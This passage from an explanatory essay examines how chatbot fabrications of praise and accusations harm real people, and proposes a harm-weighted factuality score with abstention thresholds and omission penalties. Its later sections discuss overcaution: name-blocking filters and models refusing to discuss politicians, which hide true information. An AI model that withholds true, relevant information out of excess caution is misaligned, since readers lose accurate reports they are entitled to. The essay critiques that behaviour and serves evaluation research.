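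### When praise turns into damage

Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013), in *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, found that false praise, once corrected, also left its subject worse off. They invented a Nevada state senator, Michael Davis, and a newspaper story that credited him with a law to reduce the cost of college. A correction then explained that an editor had made a mistake and that another senator, Harold Davis, deserved the credit.

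In the first experiment, 253 students rated how warmly they felt about Michael Davis on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.6 among those who read only his biography, 7.1 among those who also read the false story praising him, and 5.8 among those who read the story and the correction. The correction lowered his rating by more than the praise had raised it.

The second experiment, with 323 students, compared praise with blame. Some read a false story that Harold Davis had led the opposition to the law and stopped it. Each student rated him after reading his biography, after the false story and after the correction.

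| False story | Senators rated | Change after the story | Change after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Michael only | +0.97 | −1.27 |
| Praise | Both | +0.69 | −0.52 |
| Blame | Michael only | −2.07 | −0.50 |
| Blame | Both | −2.62 | −0.13 |

(Both columns show the change from the student's first rating. The −0.13 could easily be due to chance.)

In both versions, Davis ended up further below his starting point after corrected praise than after corrected blame. Cobb and colleagues did not test that difference directly, so its size is uncertain. But the drop after corrected praise appeared in every experiment, including a third experiment with 997 students at another university.

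Cobb and colleagues attribute the drop to overcorrection. Readers who learn that a story is false try to undo its influence, but they have to guess how large it was. In their account, readers overestimate the influence of praise for a politician and correct too much, but underestimate the influence of blame and correct too little. The experiments did not measure these guesses.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. One is that Michael suffered by comparison with Harold, but his rating fell further when students didn't have to rate Harold. Some of them may still have compared the two men, because every correction named Harold as the real sponsor. The other explanation is that students blamed Michael for not having sponsored the law. In the third experiment, half of the students learned that he had not yet taken office when it passed, and they lowered his rating by about as much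 as the others did.

A flattering fabrication can therefore damage its subject after someone exposes it. Readers thought less of Davis even though he had not claimed credit for the law and the newspaper accepted responsibility for the error. If a school learns that Marsh never won Teacher of the Year, she could end up worse off than if the award had never been mentioned.

The effect may be weaker for a teacher, however, because part of the explanation is that people expect little good of politicians and so easily discount praise of them. Cobb and colleagues also discuss a 1975 experiment in which participants received made-up scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Good scores continued to improve observers' opinions of a participant's ability even after the researchers revealed that the scores were meaningless. The experiment had no group without scores, so it can't show how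 much of the lasting difference came from the good scores and how much from the bad ones. But it suggests that false praise of an ordinary person's ability might last after a correction.

### Why readers may give blame more weight

Skowronski and Carlston argued in a 1989 review that people treat immoral acts as stronger evidence of character than moral ones. This can be reasonable. Suppose that 1% of honest people and 30% of dishonest people have a theft conviction. A conviction is then 30 times as likely for a dishonest person, while a clean record is only about 1.4 times as likely for an honest one, so the conviction is much stronger evidence of character.

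For ability, the pattern is reversed, and a success reveals more than a failure. A chess champion sometimes loses to a weaker player, but a weak player never wins a championship. Most of the praise that models are known to invent concerns ability, such as prizes and degrees, while most of the accusations concern morality. A reader could therefore have good reason to weigh both Marsh's award and her conviction heavily. This argument is about first impressions and doesn't show which of the two would better survive a correction.

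People may also find bad news easier to believe. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, wrote pairs of statements that presented the same fact as either a danger or a benefit, such as that 10% of people who try something get hurt or that 90% do it safely. On a seven-point scale for truth, 202 American volunteers gave the warnings an average of 4.74 and the benefits 4.34. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

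Fessler and colleagues explain this by how much harm each kind of mistake could do. Ignoring a true warning could have killed our ancestors, while heeding a false one usually wasted only some effort. The statements they studied were not about individuals, but an employer faces a similar imbalance. If a school has several good applicants, turning Marsh down by mistake does it little harm, while hiring a thief could do it a lot. The head might therefore act on an accusation that he thinks is probably false, and a correction that left him with even a slight doubt might not get her the job.

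### Readers of chatbots

None of these experiments used false text from a chatbot, and their participants nearly always received an explicit correction soon after the falsehood. Most people whom a chatbot misdescribes never have the error corrected. A parent who reads about Marsh's conviction may never look into it.

The figures from before the correction measure the effect of uncorrected claims. In the second experiment on Michael Davis, false blame moved opinion two to four times as far as false praise did. The two stories weren't perfectly matched, and his first ratings had more room to fall than to rise. The readers were also students, who had a personal interest in cheaper college. Even so, the result supports the view that uncorrected accusations harm people more than uncorrected praise helps them.

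The newspaper's editor admitted the mistake about Davis, but Marsh would probably have to correct the chatbot's error about the award herself. The head might admire her honesty, or he might suspect that the chatbot had found the award in an old CV of hers. If he suspects her of lying, the damage could be greater than any that Cobb and colleagues measured.

Corrections might not work much better if they explain that chatbots make things up. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested whether corrections work better when they explain that the falsehood came from an honest error or from deliberate deception. In the second of their two experiments, they found no evidence that either explanation helped. They studied false claims about events, so the result may not apply to claims about people.

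Knowing from the start that a chatbot wrote the text could make more difference, because a sceptical reader may never believe the claim. Frederick Riehl soon rejected ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters, whom he knew. But people can trust a text less and still be influenced by it just as much. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a flattering reply more when told that a human had written it, but its effect on how right they felt did not change significantly. Those people were judging their own conduct, and readers might respond differently to a claim about a stranger's criminal record.

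The effect of false praise on its subject also depends on how many readers learn the truth. If *p* is the share who do, the figures for students who rated only Michael Davis give these average changes in his rating:

$$\text{praise: } 0.97(1-p) - 1.27p \qquad\qquad \text{blame: } -2.07(1-p) - 0.50p$$

False praise starts to hurt the person it describes when more than 43% of readers learn the truth, while false blame hurts him however many learn it. Above about 80%, false praise hurts him more than false blame does. The figures from students who rated both senators raise these thresholds to 57% and about 90%. The thresholds are rough because they come from small groups of students and assume that readers learn the truth about false praise as often as about false blame.

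That assumption is probably wrong for Marsh. An interviewer is likely to discover that an award is false, which could well count against her. A false conviction may prevent her from getting an interview, so it would often go uncorrected.

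## How to build a factuality score weighted by harm

A score weighted by harm uses the same list of atomic claims as factual precision, but it adds up the harm weights of the false claims instead of counting them. Researchers have already built most of the parts, but mainly for medical advice and disaster news, not for claims about people.

### From a list of claims to a total

Splitting a text into claims needs more care here than it does for factual precision. If a splitter turned a detailed account of the theft invented about Helen Marsh into four false claims, each with a weight of 20, the model would lose 80 points for one invention. The checker should therefore group claims that depend on the same invention and apply one penalty per group, equal to the highest weight in the group.

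The tester then has to check which claims are false. This is often impossible for claims about private people, so the tester can report the score as a range. The low end counts every uncheckable claim as true, and the high end counts them all as false. If the range is too wide to be useful, the tester needs volunteers who can check the claims about themselves.

Raters also label every claim, true or false, as flattering, damaging or neutral. Buyl and colleagues had models rate whole descriptions on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". For single claims, it makes more sense to ask whether the claim would make a typical reader think better or worse of someone. Raters should see the claim without the name, so that their opinion of the person doesn't affect the label. The label does not enter the sum, but a developer needs it to report flattering and damaging claims separately.

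The weight of a false claim depends on how many readers would believe it and how much harm it would do if they did, which in turn depends on what they use the text for:

$$H(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in F_y} w(a) \qquad\qquad w(a) = b(a) \times s(a, u)$$

*A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of claims in text *y*, and *F<sub>y</sub>* contains the false ones. The share of readers who would believe claim *a* is *b(a)*, and *s(a, u)* is the harm the claim would do if every reader believed it and used the text for purpose *u*. If every weight is 1, *H* is the share of claims that are false.

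Suppose 80% of readers would believe each of the three errors about Marsh. If raters put the harm of the conviction at 25, the award at 1.25 and the birth year at 0.25, multiplying each rating by 0.8 gives weights of 20, 1 and 0.2. The weights add up to 21.2, and dividing by the ten claims in her biography gives a score of 2.12. The unit of harm is arbitrary, since only the ratios affect a comparison between models.

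Dividing by the number of claims can make the score worse when an error is removed. Deleting the conviction cuts the score from 2.12 to 0.13, as it should, but deleting the wrong birth year raises it to 2.33, because nearly the same harm is spread over nine claims instead of ten. A model could also halve its score by adding ten trivial truths about Marsh, which would do nothing to protect her. The average is fine for comparing models that make the same number of claims, but otherwise the total per biography is safer.

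*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a similar formula for medical chatbots. The formula uses hand-set weights for risky language, such as telling a patient to change a dose, and adjusts for answer length. But it doesn't check whether the advice is right, so a high score shows only that an answer contains a lot of risky language.

### Two models compared

Suppose two models each make 100 claims about people, and the weights are 0.2 for a date, 1 for an award and 20 for a conviction.

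| | Wrong dates | Invented awards | Invented convictions | Factual precision | Harm total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 90% | 8.4 |
| Model B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 94% | 21 |

Model B is more accurate but does more harm, and a single claim accounts for 20 of its 21 harm points. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the weight assigned to a conviction. If that weight were below 7.4, Model B would have the lower harm total as well as the higher precision.

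The purpose of the text can also reverse the ranking. If employers use the biographies for hiring and an invented award weighs 3 instead of 1, Model A's total rises to 24.4, which is worse than Model B's 21. The ranking reverses only because the award's weight rises while the conviction's stays the same. If every weight tripled, the totals would be 25.2 and 63, and Model A would still score better.

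*HALF* (2025), a method for testing the fairness of language models, applies a single weight to each setting. Severe settings get three times the weight of mild ones, and moderate settings get twice the weight of mild ones. It moves a translation system into the severe group if a hospital or an asylum court relies on it. These weights are useful for combining results from different settings, but they can't change which of two models does better within one setting. A developer who raises only the weight of fabricated awards has to explain why, since employers care about fabricated convictions too.

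One invented conviction in 100 claims is also very little evidence. If 1% of Model B's claims are invented convictions in the long run, there is a 37% chance that another 100 claims would contain none. Its total would then be about 1. A test with 10,000 claims would contain about 100 invented convictions, so chance would matter much less. As in the proposed test on court reporters, the claims should cover many people.

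### Rating severity and believability

Wanner and colleagues' VITAL metrics are the closest existing metrics to a weighted version of factual precision. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, and VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that a source supports. When Wanner and colleagues falsified the key fact in answers to questions with one right answer, ordinary precision fell from 82.6% to 76.6%, while VITAL precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

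In answers to open-ended requests, including biographies, one falsehood lowered VITAL precision only from 82.7% to 75.4%, because GPT-4o had labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital. A stricter version flags any answer with an unsupported vital claim. It caught 74% of the falsified open-ended answers but also flagged 53% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. Wanner and colleagues suggest weighting every claim by importance, but add that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from".

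*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated the severity of errors directly. Wang asked 21 open models 10,000 questions, some designed to provoke inventions, and had other models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in half-point steps. The unweighted error rates of Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 59.2% and 60.7%, but Wang estimated that Llama would make about three times as many errors of severity 3 or more (9,750 per million questions, compared with 3,252 for Qwen).

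Wang summarises each model by a slope, which describes how quickly its errors become rarer as severity rises. His leading example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have the same error rate but very different slopes. This example is less convincing, because he estimates almost the same number of errors at severity 3 or more for both models (4,261 and 4,260 per million). A harm-weighted score should therefore use the number of errors at each severity level and ignore the slope.

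His scale also measures how wrong an answer is, regardless of the harm it does. Marsh's invented award and invented conviction would probably both score 3.5, because each is stated confidently and confined to part of an answer.

The model judges often disagreed about severity. On a measure of reliability where 1 is perfect, a single judge scored 0.374 and the average of two judges scored 0.545. Three human raters scored much higher, at 0.66 individually and 0.85 when averaged. A person reviewed 340 verdicts of "moderate error" and found 33.5% of them far too harsh, often because the answer was right but wordy or hedged. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a human considered at least a moderate error, but two thirds of the answers they flagged at that level were false alarms. Model judges could therefore pick out claims for people to rate, but they shouldn't set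 the weights alone.

A benchmark of medical advice offers a way to reduce this problem. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had doctors rate in advance the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a particular antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action. The automatic grader then only had to match a chatbot's advice to the list, and it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78).

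To score biographies, people could set weights before the test for false claims about convictions, degrees, awards and birth years, and a model would sort each false claim into one of those groups. A human rater would still need to judge claims whose harm depends on who reads them, such as an invented marriage. For accusations, raters should also count the damage that can remain after a correction.

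Believability is a separate rating from harm. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) collected false claims about hurricanes and wildfires from Reddit and had people rate how believable and how harmful they were. One claim was that hurricanes get their names at random, which few people would believe and would hurt nobody. Another was that a $750 emergency payment from the American government was a loan, which could stop survivors from applying for it. Language models reproduced the human ratings better than older text classifiers did, especially when the prompt included examples rated by people. But nearly all the claims were about events and public agencies, so models may do worse at judging whether a reader would believe that a particular teacher is a thief.

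Wording also affects whether readers believe a claim. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that the usual labels treat a hedged falsehood that a reader discounts the same as a confident one that the reader acts on. Under the formula above, a warning that halved the share of readers who believed Marsh had been convicted would halve the claim's weight to 10. A developer might then be tempted to attach a warning to everything, but a general disclaimer may not change anyone's mind. The believability rating should therefore come from showing people the text and asking what they believe.

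### Choosing the weights

No measurement can show that a false conviction is exactly 20 times as bad as a false award. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with medical errors and chose weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. They tried many combinations, looked for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of models, and took the lowest weights that met their standard of stability. This method protects the ranking against small disagreements about the weights, but it doesn't establish that a severe medical error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

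*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which scores AI advice on cancer treatment, also tested its weights. The most serious error, approving an unsupported therapy, has a weight of 0.30, and two other components have weights of 0.20 each. Moving any weight up or down by 0.05, and adjusting the others in proportion, left the ranking of systems unchanged. But the test covered only ratios of 1.1 to 2.1 between the largest weight and either of the other two, while people may disagree by a factor of ten or more about how to weight false praise against false blame.

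In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared methods for deciding which of a model's answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept without review. They sorted the questions into three levels of possible harm. The ranking of the methods hardly changed whether they weighted the levels equally, as 1, 2 and 4, or as 1, 3 and 9.

The scores themselves changed much more. On one dataset, the best method could accept 34.6% of the work with an error rate of at most 20% when all questions counted equally, but only 19.9% under the steepest weights. On another, the figures rose slightly. The datasets differed because accuracy fell from 79% on the least harmful questions to 43% on the most harmful ones in the first, but rose from 38% to 50% in the second. A language model drafted the harm levels and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician validated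 them.

Weights change a ranking only when models make different mixes of errors. If every model invented awards and convictions in the same proportion, any set of weights would rank them in the same order as a plain count of errors. Models A and B have very different mixes, and different sets of weights from published work rank them in opposite orders. The next table counts wrong dates and invented awards as mild errors and the invented conviction as a severe one.

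| Source of the weights | Mild | Severe | Model A's total | Model B's total | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 | B |
| *HALF* | 1 | 3 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 1 | 9 | 10 | 14 | A |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 24 | 10 | 29 | A |

None of these sources uses weights designed for biographies, and *HALF* applies its weights to settings rather than individual errors. A developer could get more relevant weights by asking people how many false awards they would accept in their own biographies to avoid one false conviction. The answers would vary widely, and employers might answer differently from job applicants, but the range of answers would at least show which weights to test.

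### When a model should leave a claim out

The harm total alone gives a model no reason to write anything, since an empty biography scores zero. Testers who want useful answers must therefore also reward true claims. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs *c* points, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, stating it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average. This is more than nothing when

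$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 1, a model should state a claim only if its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 95% with *c* = 19.

Using the harm weights from the earlier example as penalties gives a different threshold for each kind of claim: 95% for a conviction, 50% for an award and 17% for a date. A model would score well by guessing Marsh's birth year even when the guess was probably wrong. A minimum penalty of 1 for every falsehood would prevent this and partly address the objection that weighting by harm lets developers ignore small errors.

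In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed such thresholds for ordinary benchmarks, calling them "explicit confidence targets". Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence was above a target *t*, and a statement that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For a target of 75%, they list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some student exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

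Kalai and colleagues called it ideal to base the penalty on real-world harm, but rejected this as impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that even an arbitrary confidence target allows fair grading as long as the instructions state it. A biography is harder to grade than a single question because one target has to cover every claim in it. A model that followed a 95% target throughout would leave out Marsh's choir and chess team as well as any doubtful crimes.

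Only the ratio between reward and penalty matters. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version that, at a threshold of 85%, awards 0.15 for a right answer and deducts 0.85 for a wrong one. It adds that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

Current models don't reliably follow such incentives either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers raised the stated penalty for errors and found that models kept answering hard questions even when the likely loss far outweighed the likely gain. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so rising confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, tended to decline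 only if its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points, far below the penalty of 19.

Training a model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has also proved difficult. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one attempt that left a model's decisions unaffected by the stated threshold and another that changed them only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that one group of researchers blamed the noise from training on many targets at once, while another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every target. The paper aims to train a single model that serves them all.

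A simpler approach is to apply the threshold outside the model. The model drafts the biography and gives its confidence in each claim, and a separate program removes any accusation below 95% and any award below 50%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites evidence that filtering answers by stated confidence improves scores, but also that models tend to overstate it. If accusations with a stated confidence of 95% are true only 80% of the time, each one lowers the score by 3 points on average at *c* = 19.

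The program would need checked examples to set its confidence cut-offs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, which should keep errors below 20%. This cut-off failed to do so in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and method in which any answers were accepted. For biographies, the checked examples would have to include many accusations, because a model's confidence could predict accuracy well for claims about academic degrees but poorly for claims about crimes.

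### True accusations that go missing

The main objection to heavy weights is that they also remove true reports of wrongdoing. Suppose a model could make 1,000 accusations, each with an accurate confidence of 90%, so that about 900 are true and 100 are false. If a true accusation earns 1 point and a false one loses 19 (*c* = 19), making them all would earn about 900 points and lose about 1,900, so the model scores best by making none. Readers would then lose about 900 true accusations in order to prevent about 100 false ones.

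A 95% threshold would tend to protect wrongdoers who received little press coverage, including some whom voters or patients have good reason to look up. Models are trained on a great deal of text about national scandals and can assign very high confidence to claims about them. Their confidence would be much lower if the only source were one report in a local paper that a councillor took bribes, or that a care home's owner had lost her licence.

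A filter on a person's name is an extreme version of the same policy. As *c* rises, the threshold approaches 100%, until no accusation passes. A block like the one on Jonathan Turley's name in ChatGPT, which 404 Media reported in 2024, prevents a false accusation from recurring, but it also hides true information about his career and about other people with the same name. If a developer blocked Brian Hood's name, the block would remove the false story that he took part in the bribery, but also the true story that he exposed it.

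A score that counts only false claims treats blocking a person's name, or refusing to discuss any serving politician, as a perfect result. FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average, so neither policy would lower a model's score.

Political figures are the clearest case of people the public needs to be able to criticise. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed less readily with false attacks on world leaders than with false praise. But that study used only false or misleading statements, so it can't show whether the models would also withhold true criticism. A fuller test would add one documented failing and one documented achievement for each leader. A model that can distinguish true criticism from false would accept the documented failing and reject the false attack, whereas one that avoids criticism would reject both.

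### Counting what a model leaves out

The best reply to the objection is to penalise omissions as well. Testers would list each subject's documented wrongdoing, such as court judgments and the findings of professional regulators, and charge *m* points for each relevant item a model left out. If an accusation has a probability *p* of being true, leaving it out now costs *pm* points on average, and the threshold falls to

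$$p > \frac{c}{1+c+m}$$

With *c* = 19, an omission penalty of 1.2 lowers the threshold below 90%, which restores the 900 true reports along with the 100 false ones. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 76%. Nearly a quarter of the accusations that only just passed would then be false, so the penalty needs limits. Testers could apply it to officials and licensed professionals and set it to zero for everyone else. The threshold for an accusation against someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen would stay at 95%.

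A score that ignores omissions can miss most severe errors. In the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues, more than 80% of severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. They also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything. This adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the real systems. A biography score could include a similar baseline, a chatbot that refuses every question about a person, so that developers could see how much harm refusing causes.

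The medical figures depend on what the doctors expected an answer to contain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict grader often counted implied advice as missing. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might not expect from a chatbot. It is even less clear what a complete biography should contain, so the list of required items should be short and exclude wrongdoing that is irrelevant to the question. For example, a parent who asks who teaches chemistry does not need to hear about a shoplifting conviction from the teacher's youth.

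Penalties for omissions also favour long answers. When Wu and colleagues penalised excessive length, their ranking of models hardly changed, but the result might differ for answers about people. A longer answer gives a chatbot more chances to invent something, so testers should check whether any gain in coverage comes with more fabrications.

### What to publish beside the total

A single total hides whether a model is accurate or merely quiet. Suppose that the people in the earlier example had 12 documented acts of wrongdoing between them, and that a fuller report on Models A and B looked like this:

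| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False favourable claims | 8 of 60 (13%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| False unfavourable claims | 0 of 0 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| False neutral claims | 2 of 40 (5%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
| Documented wrongdoing omitted | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Harm total without omissions | 8.4 | 21 |

Model A has made no accusations, true or false, so its error rate for unfavourable claims is unknown rather than zero. Model B has reported nine real acts of wrongdoing and invented one, an error rate of 10%. An employer who reads an accusation from Model B can use that rate to judge how far to trust it, although ten claims are far too few for a reliable estimate.

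The developer should also publish the points at which the ranking changes. If omissions are not counted, Model A has the lower total when an invented conviction weighs more than 7.4, so Model B is the better choice for a reader who gives it a weight of 5. If the conviction keeps its weight of 20 and each omission adds *m* points, Model A totals 8.4 + 12*m* and Model B totals 21 + 3*m*. Model B then has the lower total whenever *m* is above 1.4, so it comes out ahead even if leaving out a real act of wrongdoing counts as only slightly worse than inventing an award.
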